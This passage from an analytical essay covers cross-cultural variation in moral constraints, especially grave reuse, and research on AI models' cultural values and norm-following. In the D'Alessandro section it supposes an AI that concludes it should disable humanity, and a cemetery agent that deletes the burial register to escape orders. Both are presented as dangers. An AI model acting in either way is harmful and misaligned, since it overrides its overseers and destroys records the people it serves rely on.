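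People can understand that a wrong was accidental and still treat it as serious. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe, even if the couple had no idea they were related, and expect innocent people to suffer for it. They still distinguish deliberate wrongs from accidental ones, even in cases of incest, but blame is not their only concern. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone. The Himba and Yasawan answers may therefore show which excuses people accept for particular acts, rather than whether they notice intentions.

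### The ban on killing, level by level

The principle against killing looks secure, but it has the same gap as the one about the dead. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues write in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020) that every culture prohibits at least some form of homicide. Rachels and Rachels's argument about the rules a society needs to survive, which gave little support to the principle about graves, also supports the one against killing. But that argument covers only a society's own members. It gives a society no reason to spare its enemies, and slaveholding societies have often let owners kill slaves with little or no penalty.

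Cultures have different rules about what counts as self-defence, how much provocation excuses a killing, and which crimes deserve death. They disagree most about revenge. Curry and colleagues cite a survey of 168 societies on vengeance by a victim's kin, which often means killing. People considered it legitimate in 90 of them, and a moral duty in 38 of those 90. Avenging a brother was therefore required in 38 societies and wrong in the 78 where vengeance was not considered legitimate. These rules are as directly opposed as the rules about exhumation in Cork and in the Greek village of Potamia.

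People also disagree about whether killing is acceptable when it would save more lives. Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 people online about three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the first, someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one worker instead. In the second, that track loops back to the five, so the trolley would kill them if the one worker's body did not stop it. In the third, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path.

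On average, 81%, 72% and 51% of participants would sacrifice the one person in the three cases. People in all 42 countries ranked the cases in the same order, but support varied between countries, and the footbridge case showed strong signs of cultural influence. Pushing the man is the closest of the three to Nozick's example of punishing an innocent man to calm a mob, and about half the participants would do it. The sample was far from representative, since roughly a third were young, college-educated men. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a horticultural population in Nicaragua was also very willing to sacrifice one person for several.

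As with burial in wet clay, some of the variation between countries may reflect different circumstances rather than different values. Awad and colleagues found more support for sacrifice in countries where people can easily replace their friends, with a correlation of 0.67 for the first case. They suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people risk more by holding a view that makes them seem untrustworthy.

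Cultures also vary in who may decide whether a person is killed. In Iran, a murder victim's family may demand the killer's execution, forgive him or accept money instead. In the United States, prosecutors, juries and governors decide, and a family that wants mercy can only ask for it. Since 2002, Dutch law has let a doctor end the life of a suffering patient who requests it, under strict conditions. In many other countries, the doctor would be guilty of homicide despite the patient's request.

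### Extreme case or clear case?

Graves may be a misleading guide to other constraints because disturbing them does not obviously harm any living person. In Drammen, a shortage of space is a good reason to open a lapsed grave, but no society treats a shortage of housing as a good reason to kill neighbours, at least those in the same community. The six groups studied by Haidt and colleagues also differed much more over the neglected grave than over the injured child, though that comparison rests on one story of each kind.

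The alternative is that constraints on graves have the same structure as other constraints. People agree on a core, then differ over whom it protects, which exceptions it allows and who may grant them. This structure is easier to see with graves because cemetery rules state the waiting period and who can object. Barrett and colleagues' results on theft are the best evidence for this view, because theft harms a living victim and societies still disagreed widely about how much intent matters.

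Both views are partly right, because each is strongest at a different level. The burial evidence makes the principles behind other constraints look weaker and more local than they are, and it exaggerates how easily convenience can justify an exception. It is a much better guide to variation in other exceptions and in who has the right to decide. These vary for killing and stealing too, sometimes so much that one society requires what another forbids.

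An AI agent can therefore apply a presumption against killing or stealing across cultures with much more confidence than a presumption against opening graves. Holding back is also a safer default here than it would have been in Potamia's graveyard, because an agent that declines to help with a killing will rarely wrong anyone. An avenger in one of those 38 societies might still feel wronged by the refusal.

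The presumption gives an agent less guidance in ordinary work than it seems to. Suppose an agent runs a storage warehouse and finds that a customer hasn't paid for a year. It knows that stealing is wrong, but whether selling the customer's furniture would be stealing depends on how long the local law makes the warehouse owner wait, what notice the customer must receive and who has to approve the sale. The agent would need to ask almost the same questions about a lapsed grave in Luxembourg.

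## Whose moral views do current AI models express?

If nobody gives an agent the local rule on graves or unpaid storage, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Most of the evidence about what models have learned comes from opinion surveys, which can show whether a model's answers resemble those of Germans or Pakistanis. But a model that answers like a German could still describe Pakistan's burial rules correctly, and a model that describes them correctly could still break them while completing a task. Researchers have tested models' opinions far more thoroughly than their accuracy about local norms, and have hardly tested their conduct.

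Researchers have also often been vague about whose views they want a model to match. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways and found that many did not properly define the target population. Dönmez and Falenska also distinguish values, which are broad priorities such as equality, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a particular setting. This is close to the difference between principles and rules, and opinion surveys mostly measure principles.

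### Fifty-five divisive questions

The World Values Survey is a repeated international survey of moral, religious and political attitudes. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 of its questions to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Pourdavood chose them from a pool of 353, giving priority to those on which national averages differed most. They covered six areas: moral questions (such as abortion), gender and family, religion, tolerance, political authority, and economics. Claude answered each question five times, and Pourdavood compared its answers with averages from 90 countries.

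Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86), followed by those of the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked only fourteenth (0.77), and Libya ranked last (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeat answers, Claude's answer was higher or lower than all 90 national averages.

| Question and scale | Claude's answer | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|
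| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Is it justifiable for parents to beat children? (1 never, 10 always) | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 |
| Do men make better leaders? (1 strongly agree, 4 strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |

Pourdavood correctly describes these as positions that no human population holds, but comparing Claude with national averages makes it look stranger than it is. A national average can reach 10 only if everybody answers 10. People answer in whole numbers, so an average of 9.02 means that some of them chose 10, as Claude did. Claude's answers look more like those of one very consistent person. A single Dane with consistently liberal opinions, for example, would also fall outside the range of national averages on many of these questions.

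The choice of questions also limits the conclusion. The study used divisive questions, which makes sense because a question on which every country agrees can't show which country a model resembles. But the result then applies only to disputed subjects, so a finding about two thirds of these questions can't be extended to two thirds of morality. The study doesn't show whether Claude's views on murder or theft differ from anyone else's, and its method would tend to leave out any moral principle common to all 90 countries. None of the six areas covers the treatment of the dead, either.

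Within those limits, the profile was stable. Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions. When Pourdavood removed the instruction that introduced the questions as a survey, Claude declined to answer 44% of the time instead of 15%, but the answers it gave barely changed. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost the same profile. Pourdavood suspects the profile comes from the written principles Anthropic uses in training. That is plausible, but the study included no other company's models, so it can't separate the effect of those principles from that of the training data.

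### "I'm writing to you from Egypt"

People with a dilemma seldom ask an AI model for a number from 1 to 10, so Pourdavood rewrote each survey question as a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do now that their 19-year-old son has said he is gay. Another copy of Claude rated each reply on the survey's scale, and a human coder who checked 40 replies agreed closely with its ratings.

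To see whether Claude's answers would change with the user's country, Pourdavood then used cultural prompting, repeating the requests with an opening sentence that said where the user was writing from. The 12 countries included Sweden, Japan, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Egypt. Claude's average position barely changed for any of them, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Pourdavood reports modest changes in tone, but the mix of firm and cautious advice was much the same across countries. Claude left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of replies.

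A shift towards Egyptian opinion would raise the number on some scales and lower it on others, so the changes can cancel out in an average. Counting individual changes is safer. Pourdavood could compare 545 pairs of question and country. Naming the country made no difference to Claude's position in about three quarters of them. In the other 138, Claude's position moved towards the country's actual opinion 83 times and away from it 55 times.

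Whether that is a fault depends on the level of the constraint. Parents in Cairo and Stockholm may both be better off with the same advice not to reject a son. But if cemetery managers in Cork and Drammen ask whether they may reuse a grave after 80 years, the same answer will be wrong for one of them.

Earlier research had found models easier to steer. In 2024 Tao and colleagues reported that several versions of GPT gave answers reflecting values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the models were told to answer as a person from a particular country, their answers matched that country's values more closely for 71 to 81% of countries. However, telling a model to answer as an Egyptian is different from telling it that the user is Egyptian.

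Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested that difference on newer models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer each model's answers came to those of real respondents in the named country, on a scale where 100 is the greatest possible distance. The models started between 31 and 37 points away.

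| Model | Told the user's country | Asked to answer as someone from there | Asked to predict what someone there would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

These results partly contradict Pourdavood's. When Wedgwood and colleagues named the user's country, the models' answers moved by 15 to 17 points from their answers in English with no country named. But asking in the local language had already moved them by 11 to 14 points, and little of the movement was towards the country's real opinions. GPT-5.4 was much better at predicting what people in a country think than at adjusting its answers to a user from there. Adjusting so little may be reasonable, since nobody had asked it to agree with the user.

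Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, found far larger changes when they built whole scenarios around a country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 out of 10 for political bias when the scenario named no culture, but averaged 2.7 across 12 countries. But the subjects also changed, from American party politics to matters such as religion and colonialism, so the model may simply have been less biased on those subjects. The study's human raters also disagreed about what counted as bad behaviour. Only one of 11 questions about this drew the same majority answer in all 12 countries. This disagreement is a reason for caution about any study in which a single model or person classifies the replies, including Pourdavood's.

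All these models are now some way behind the newest ones. The most recent in any such test seem to be GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares their descriptions of 40 countries with World Values Survey data and finds them better at placing countries than at tracking how those countries have changed. A similar weakness with burial law would matter in Scotland, where a model trained on the 2025 rules would miss the 2026 change to grave rights. No published test appears to cover models released in the last months of 2026.

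### Models made in China

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten American models and ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. One was the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how well 36 statements about care, equality, rewarding merit, loyalty, authority and purity describe them. The other was a set of 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in each condition, in English and in Chinese. Haslett and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 5,000 for the World Values Survey questions.

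On both questionnaires, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Chinese models, this gap was only 0.03 smaller, and on the moral foundations questionnaire it was no smaller. Prompting in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly. The World Values Survey figures exclude five models that refused to answer some questions.

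A few subjects accounted for much of the difference. The models and the Americans rated statements about care highly, while the Chinese participants gave them average ratings. The models' and the Americans' answers were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

"American values" is a loose label for this, especially on the moral foundations questionnaire. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so it distinguishes the two nations poorly. The World Values Survey questions distinguish them better.

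Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause. About half the text on the web is in English, and Chinese companies may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless, which may raise the models' ratings for care.

There is some contrary evidence, but it is weak. In 2024 Xuelin Liu and colleagues found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones. The only people they compared the models with were 30 Chinese university students, whom they used as a stand-in for Westerners. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models, with mixed results. The Western models still leaned towards the United States, but neither group did well across cultures.

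These results make agreement between models poor evidence that a moral view is universal. If twenty models were trained on much the same text, treating them as independent sources is a mistake, like treating the Malagasy and the Toraja as unrelated peoples.

### A taboo that nobody mentions

A model's opinion of divorce reveals little about whether it knows local norms, such as not giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten widely used models on such knowledge in ten countries. Two native speakers helped them select 20 local sensitivities for each country. For each sensitivity, they first gave the models a short message from someone about to break the norm, then five longer requests about something else that included the same mistake as a minor detail.

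The models detected the problem in 83% of the short messages but only 50% of the longer requests. Grok 4.20's detection rate fell from 84% to 25%, and Claude Opus 4.6's only from 88% to 73%. The two kinds of request also differed in length and framing, so hiding the detail may not explain the whole drop. Detection rates were highest for the United States, at 70%, and lowest for India and Türkiye, at 38%. Most models built for a particular country or language detected fewer than 15% of the hidden problems in their own country, although many of those models were small.

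One of the benchmark's six categories is death, grief and funerals, with 150 of the longer requests on topics such as mourning, condolences and memorial customs. Models averaged 54% in this category, ranging from 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 10% for Llama 4 Maverick. The category does not appear to cover when a cemetery may open a grave, and a model that can warn a guest about funeral etiquette may not be able to answer that question correctly.

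Smaller studies suggest that models can leave out culturally specific customs when they discuss death. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked Claude in six languages how to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian answers emphasised faith and telling the community more, but left out the best-known Orthodox customs, such as coliva, a dish of sweetened wheat that mourners share at memorial services.

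But a model that follows a tradition's rules may not suit everyone in that tradition. In an example from *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests AI assistants against Muslim norms, a woman's aunts want a large gathering on the fortieth day after her mother's death, and she asks for help to do it "the full way". Gemma-4-31B helped her plan a ceremony of wailing and lost marks because Islamic teaching forbids ritual wailing. An assistant called Ansari gained marks for gently declining. But the woman had not mentioned her religion, and Muslim families differ over how to mourn, as they do over the reuse of graves.

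Knowing a norm is also of limited use if a user can easily talk the model out of it. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on everyday situations from 75 countries. Given only the country, the models picked the locally appropriate behaviour from two options 76 to 87% of the time, but the advice they wrote in their own words fitted the local norm only 58 to 75% of the time. When the researchers named no country, the advice suited English-speaking countries much better than others. Naming the country closed most of that gap.

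Arif and colleagues then added a false statement about the local norm, such as that people in Indonesia open presents as soon as they receive them. The share of advice that fitted the real norm fell to between 16 and 43%. When the researchers blocked the false statement inside one of the models, so that it could not affect the answer, the share rose from 14% to 67%, about the same as without the statement. The model therefore already contained information about the real norm, but the user's false statement had overridden it. Larger models may resist better, as the largest of these three did. But the lawyer in Stafford County called the Seddon cemetery "abandoned", and an agent that accepted such claims without checking would be easy to mislead.

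### Universal or local?

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao et al., 2026) asked 21 models directly whether a norm applies to everyone or only to one community. It labels 975 of its 3,323 norms universal, such as the ban on torture, and the rest specific to one of 49 countries. When the models classified norms one at a time, none mistook a local norm for a universal one more than 8% of the time. Some models often made the opposite mistake. GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms local, while Llama 4 Scout did so for only 0.2%.

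Models that did well at this classification were still unreliable in conversation. Liang and colleagues also showed the models false statements, such as one that presented a local custom as everyone's duty. The six best classifiers accepted the mistake or introduced a new one in 40 to 42% of cases.

The benchmark's labels are open to question. The norms it calls universal come from human-rights documents, medical ethics, values frameworks and datasets for testing AI, rather than from evidence about what societies accept. Some of the norms it calls local are found more widely. For example, it assigns to China a norm against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, because this recalls a funeral ritual. Japan has the same taboo for much the same reason, yet in one of the tests a model that linked the norm to Japan would lose marks.

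The bigger problem for burial is that a model must classify each norm as either universal or specific. If the principle of respecting the dead is shared but the rule about opening graves is local, either label for "do not disturb a grave" would be misleading.

### What agents do

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what a model predicts and how it acts as an agent. The evidence on social norms is limited and mostly old. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues published CASA, a test in which web agents encountered cultural norms while shopping or using discussion forums. The agents showed awareness of the relevant norms less than 10% of the time and violated them more than 40% of the time. Agents have improved much since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how current agents behave. More recently, Huang and colleagues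 found that agents rarely follow unstated house rules, but those rules were not about culture.

Newer tests come closer to the kind a cemetery would need. *WorldBench* (2026) gives agents tasks in several languages that depend on the user's role, location and working habits, but fitting in with an office is easier than respecting a taboo. *CultureConverse* (2026) covers taboos from East and Southeast Asia. A simulated user might ask for help rearranging a meditation room without knowing that it is offensive to point one's feet at a Buddhist altar. The assistant has to spot the risk unprompted, as an agent would with the 80-year graves, but it only gives advice.

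No published test appears to give an agent a task involving a grave, a burial ground or a sacred site. The designers of such a test would also have to decide which norms apply to the agent itself. *Cultural Compass* (2026) separates norms for how people treat one another from norms for how an AI should behave. For example, a Malagasy family that opens its tomb on a day chosen by an astrologer might not let software choose the day.

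Researchers could easily build the basic test by giving an agent the plan for the 80-year graves, with the same register, map and prices each time, and changing only the town. In Drammen, a competent agent would check which leases had lapsed and propose those graves for reuse, while in Dundee it would leave the graves alone. If the instructions named no town, it would ask where the cemetery was before planning anything.

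## How can a constraint that varies by place be specified?

An agent that knows a cemetery is in Drammen still needs a way to determine whether its graves may be reused. A developer could write the answer into the agent's instructions, trust the model's judgement, or tell the agent where to look or whom to ask. Each approach works in only some cemeteries. Stating the problem exactly makes it easier to see why.

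### A permitted set that changes

Nozick's planner picks the act that best serves the goal from among those that violate no constraint. With graves, the acts that qualify depend on at least the place (l), the date of the last burial (d), the religious status of the ground (r) and the objections people have made (o). Write P(l, d, r, o) for the set of acts permitted in those circumstances. The agent's task is then:

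choose the act a in P(l, d, r, o) with the highest G(a),

where G(a) is, as before, how well the act serves the goal.

Money affects only G. If land prices double, reusing a grave saves more, but that does not add reuse to P. Even if councils in Cork and Drammen wanted cheap burials equally, the agent would give them different plans because P differs.

The three levels of a constraint each correspond to part of this formula. A shared principle excludes some acts, such as sending bones to landfill, from P everywhere. The rule is how P depends on l, d and r. The decision right determines whose objections count in o. A first cousin's objection will count in Scotland if the reuse provisions come into force, while in Singapore no relative's objection stops a government clearance.

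The agent has to describe acts precisely, because "reuse the grave" covers several. A London council may lift the remains and deepen the grave but may not move the remains to another part of the cemetery, while in Luxembourg workers may take them to an ossuary. The agent also never knows P for certain. It can read the date of the last burial in a register, but it may not have reached everyone who would object, and someone may object five months after the notice goes up. Publishing a notice and waiting are therefore also acts, and they can enlarge P, so digging that is forbidden today may be permitted in six months.

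### One request, five answers

Suppose the graves in the 80-year plan were last used in 1946, and the plan runs from 2026 to 2046. The managers send the agent the same request in every setting.

| Setting | Can the plan include reusing the 1946 graves? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| London council cemetery, 75-year rule | Yes, after public notice and six months for objections | Statute, holders of grave rights, relatives |
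| Council cemetery elsewhere in England, under the proposed 100-year rule | Not until 2046 | Statute, government approval, relatives |
| Eskilstuna, Sweden | Yes, where the grave right has lapsed | The lease and the cemetery's practice |
| Cork, Ireland | No | Perpetual rights and custom |
| Jewish section of a London council cemetery | Civil law allows it; Jewish law forbids it | Relatives in law; a rabbi in religion |

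In London the agent should plan for more graves than it needs, because a relative's objection takes a grave out of use for 25 years, which is longer than the plan covers.

Elsewhere in England, if Parliament adopted the Law Commission's scheme, the 1946 graves would reach 100 years just as the plan ended, so the agent would have to look for older ones. To reuse a grave in 2035, for example, it would need one whose last burial was in 1935 or earlier. London councils would keep their 75-year minimum for 25 years after the change. During that time, the agent would have to apply different minimum ages to two cemeteries a mile apart if the London boundary ran between them.

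In Sweden, an agent needs to know which town it is in. Eskilstuna and Umeå both grant 25-year grave rights, but Umeå leaves remains where they are after the right ends, so an agent that knew only the country would plan to dig in both towns.

Reusing graves goes against custom in Ireland, but Nordh and colleagues found no outright national ban on it. In most of Cork's graves, the family's perpetual right would stop the agent. No family holds a right to the council's own "non-perpetuity" graves, so an agent that searched only for a prohibition or a right-holder might find neither and put them at the top of its list, even though the cemetery staff found the idea of reuse confusing.

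In the Jewish section, the law permits reuse after 75 years on the same terms as in the neighbouring section, but the 80 years that have passed make no difference to an observant family. Water getting into the graves could reverse the answer, because Karo's code would then make moving the remains a duty, but a burial register is unlikely to record the water table.

### Never open a grave

The simplest design is a fixed ban that applies everywhere. Developers can write it in one line and test it easily, and it is right for Cork. In Eskilstuna it would cost the town the price of a field. In Potamia or the Malagasy highlands it would make the agent useless to families who have a duty to their dead to open the grave.

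A ban is also hard to apply in places where people agree with it. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that philosophers have no accepted way of combining absolute prohibitions with uncertainty. If the ban covers any act with some chance of causing the forbidden harm, it covers almost everything, including digging a trench for a water pipe in an old city, where the crew might hit a forgotten grave. If the ban applies only above a certain probability, say 5%, the figure is arbitrary, and the agent has no guidance when all its options are above it. Suppose a river is undercutting a cemetery, and the managers can either open 20 graves now or lose 200 next winter. A bare prohibition doesn't rank the two. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to default to inaction when two of its most basic rules conflicted. That is sensible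 in most emergencies, but here the river would destroy 200 graves.

D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Barrington's list of requirements for an adequate theory. Such a theory would forbid acts that are likely enough to breach a duty, whatever the benefits, but would let benefits justify small risks of a breach. When a breach was unavoidable, it would require the agent to choose the least serious one. A future theory may meet these requirements, but none has yet won general acceptance.

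Side constraints belong to deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions. D'Alessandro argues that deontology need not make AI safe, even though many of its prohibitions are against harming people. He counts an AI as morally aligned if its rules have a good claim to be called moral, it can apply them to almost any act, and they largely guide what it does. He counts it as safe if it is unlikely to harm people unduly, above all by causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. An AI can have one property without the other. For example, an abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can use is safe but not moral.

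He argues that an AI could be moral without being safe. He starts from a view many deontologists hold, that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Creating a person causes both pains and pleasures. If a harm is permissible only when the benefits are far greater, and the good in an ordinary life is not far greater than the bad, then having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion from the more pessimistic premise that most lives are very bad. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill went further, arguing that everyday acts slightly change when people conceive, and therefore which children are born, so anyone who acts is a partial cause of every harm in those children's lives. On the usual deontological assumptions, people should then do as little as possible. They meant this as a challenge to deontologists,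 not as advice.

An AI that accepted either argument might stop working, which would only be a nuisance. It would be dangerous if it also believed it must prevent its own future wrongs. It could then conclude that it should disable humanity first, because it expects people to use it to help create vast numbers of new beings.

D'Alessandro knows that few people would follow the argument to the end. In a footnote he endorses a reply to Mogensen and MacAskill, and he accepts that most deontologists would take such a conclusion as evidence against their theory. He worries that an AI may lack the common sense and social pressure that keep people from following the argument that far. He does not think moral alignment is pointless, but where a catastrophe is possible he would put safety before morality, partly because safety measures, unlike extinction, can usually be reversed.

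The dangerous step in D'Alessandro's argument is turning a constraint into a goal. An AI that commits one wrong now to avoid committing many later applies Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights" to its own conduct. A cemetery agent told to minimise the number of graves it ever disturbs could delete the burial register so that nobody could order it to reuse any. An agent told not to disturb a grave without permission has no such reason to delete it. A developer can therefore avoid part of the danger by careful wording. But D'Alessandro names several philosophers who defend breaking a rule once to stop oneself breaking it more often, so a model could still find reputable support for the dangerous version. Careful wording also doesn't solve the problem of uncertainty.

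### Boundaries and judgement

At the other extreme, a developer can give the agent a general principle and leave the rest to its judgement. OpenAI combines this approach with some fixed boundaries. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

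OpenAI's revised Model Spec groups its principles under five values and gives each principle a level that determines how easily it can be overridden. The fullest account of the revision is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). Nobody in a conversation can override principles at the top level, Root. OpenAI sets the System level, which can vary with the product or the user's age. Developers can change principles at the Developer level, and users can lift those at the User level by saying so. Principles at the lowest level, Guideline, can be overridden by clear context alone, without an explicit request. OpenAI wants to put as much as possible at this level to avoid being overprotective. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the result as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only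 where people need protection.

A cemetery planner would depend mainly on two of the broader principles. The first, under the value of care, is that models should follow the social and professional norms of the setting they work in and consider the people affected by the work as well as the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists this among the new defaults. The second is that a model needs explicit and specific permission before it does something with side effects on other people that are worse than social norms accept. OpenAI moved this principle from the Root level down to the User level in October. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the change, though he reports that when he consulted Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

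Local law can change OpenAI's firm rules for its models, but local custom can change only the softest. One of OpenAI's red lines, the commitments that stand above the rest, covers ChatGPT and similar products. Under its 2025 wording, adapting a model to a place must never override anything above the Guideline level, except to comply with the law. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has left the red lines unchanged, but it now puts more emphasis on breaking "applicable laws" when it explains what the Root level is for.

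If a London manager asks for graves to be reused after 70 years, the agent should run into a firm boundary. In Cork, where no national ban applies, the agent would have only the Spec's default about social norms and the need for explicit permission. A manager who replied "yes, reuse them" would seem to satisfy both, so the Spec keeps an agent from breaking the custom carelessly but doesn't stop a user who is determined to break it.

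The agent must still work out what the local custom is. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told its models to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This works for tidying a desktop, but reasonable people in Cork and Drammen disagree about reusing graves, and a compromise between their views would suit neither town. Models that barely adjust their position when told the user's country may miss this difference.

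The published examples don't help much with cases like this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one in which an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details on a bill have changed. Changed bank details are a well-known warning sign, whereas an 80-year-old grave in a register looks like any other entry. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have several sufficient reasons for the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what to do in a difficult case. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

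Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas he says Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision of the Spec widened this gap, because OpenAI cut or played down phrases such as "love humanity". If he is right, Anthropic relies more on the hope that a considerate agent will do what a considerate person would. This is only a partial answer for graves, because a conscientious cemetery manager who moved from Cork to Eskilstuna would respect the dead, but someone would still have to tell her about the 25-year period.

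### Looking up the law

A developer could have the agent find that figure in the local law. The legal-informatics researcher John Nay argued in 2022 that societies have already used law to turn vague values into directives that someone can apply. People who disagree about ethics have no agreed way to settle the matter, but they do have legislatures and courts. Judges have also spent centuries applying open-ended standards such as "reasonable care" to cases nobody foresaw, which is close to what an AI agent has to do.

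Burial is better suited than most subjects to specifying a constraint by reference to local law. A single statute can contain the waiting period, the permitted method and the list of people who may object, so an AI agent can learn from it both the rule and who has a say in the decision. The process behind the rule can also be inspected. The Law Commission heard from 632 people and organisations before it settled on a waiting period of 100 years, and that is probably more than any AI developer would consult about English graves.

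One objection is that the law often does not address the question, as in Cork. Another is that even a law that does address it needs interpretation. If Rugg is right, the usual reading of the Burial Act 1857 reversed in the 1930s though its wording did not change, so an agent that retrieved the text could reach either answer. Nay could reply that lawyers handle the same difficulty, and that a model can read the commentary as well as the Act.

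A harder objection to answer is that law reflects the values of the people who had the power to make it. An agent that took its values from Spanish tomb-digging licences in Peru, or from England's Murder Act, would have learned only the values of those in power. Democratic lawmaking reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a small religious minority can lose every vote.

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a good law. If reusing a grave saves £3,000 and the fine for unlawful exhumation is at most £200, an agent that treats the fine as just another cost will exhume the body and pay. Parliament presumably did not mean to allow exhumation to anyone willing to pay £200. To use the law as a guide to values, the agent has to rule out whatever the law forbids, and it cannot infer that from the size of the fine.

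Lastly, the law allows much that the people affected consider wrong, and lawmakers often choose not to ban it because they expect good manners to prevent it. The Jewish section in London is an example. The law is therefore a good source for the outer edge of P but a poor one for everything inside it.

### Watching what people do

Where the law gives no answer, an agent could learn from practice. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals and limits that would explain observed behaviour, and cemetery registers hold plenty of data for it. In Eskilstuna an unrelated name often appears against a plot some time after the lease has lapsed, while in Cork the later names belong to the same family. An agent that compared the two would discover the Irish custom of keeping a grave in the family without finding any law about it.

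Rules are hard to infer from behaviour because the same behaviour can fit several of them. Umeå leaves Muslim graves alone both because they are shallow and because the families would probably mind. An agent that learned "do not reuse Muslim graves" and one that learned "do not reuse shallow graves" would agree on every grave in Umeå today, but they would disagree about a Muslim grave dug to the ordinary depth. London's registers are similarly ambiguous, since councils may have left old graves alone out of distaste or to avoid the paperwork.

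Behaviour also reflects who prevailed. An agent trained on Zhoukou's records up to November 2012 would have learned that local practice is to flatten family tombs. A few more months of data would have shown half of the tombs rebuilt in the fields, but the agent would still have needed to learn that officials had flattened them and families had rebuilt them. Practice also contains little evidence about rare exceptions, such as a flooded grave, where an agent most needs help.

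### When is it worth asking?

The remaining design is for the agent to stop and ask whoever has the right to decide. This can work when the law doesn't cover the case or custom is ambiguous, and the agent doesn't need to know the local rule in advance, but it does need to know whom to ask. AI agents normally ask the user, who is the right person to ask about a changed bank account. A cemetery manager can tell the agent what the council wants, but a great-niece, a church court or, for an observant family, a rabbi may have the power to stop the work. In Stafford County, an agent working for the developer would have asked the developer, who would have said that the cemetery was abandoned.

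Asking also costs time and money, so a developer will want to know when it is worth it. Suppose reusing one grave saves S = £3,000. There is a chance p of 1% that somebody has a serious objection, and digging in spite of it would do irreversible harm that the developer values at H = £20,000. Letters and notices cost c = £60 a grave and reach half of the people who would object, so q = 0.5. (All these figures are invented.) When asking turns up an objection, the council avoids the harm but gives up the saving. Asking is therefore better than simply going ahead if

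pq(H − S) > c.

The left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × £17,000, or £85, which exceeds the right side by £25 a grave, so asking is worthwhile. Across 500 graves, the agent should expect about five serious objections, and asking would uncover two or three of them. The expected net gain is £12,500. With the other figures unchanged, asking stops being worthwhile once the chance of an objection falls below about 0.7%.

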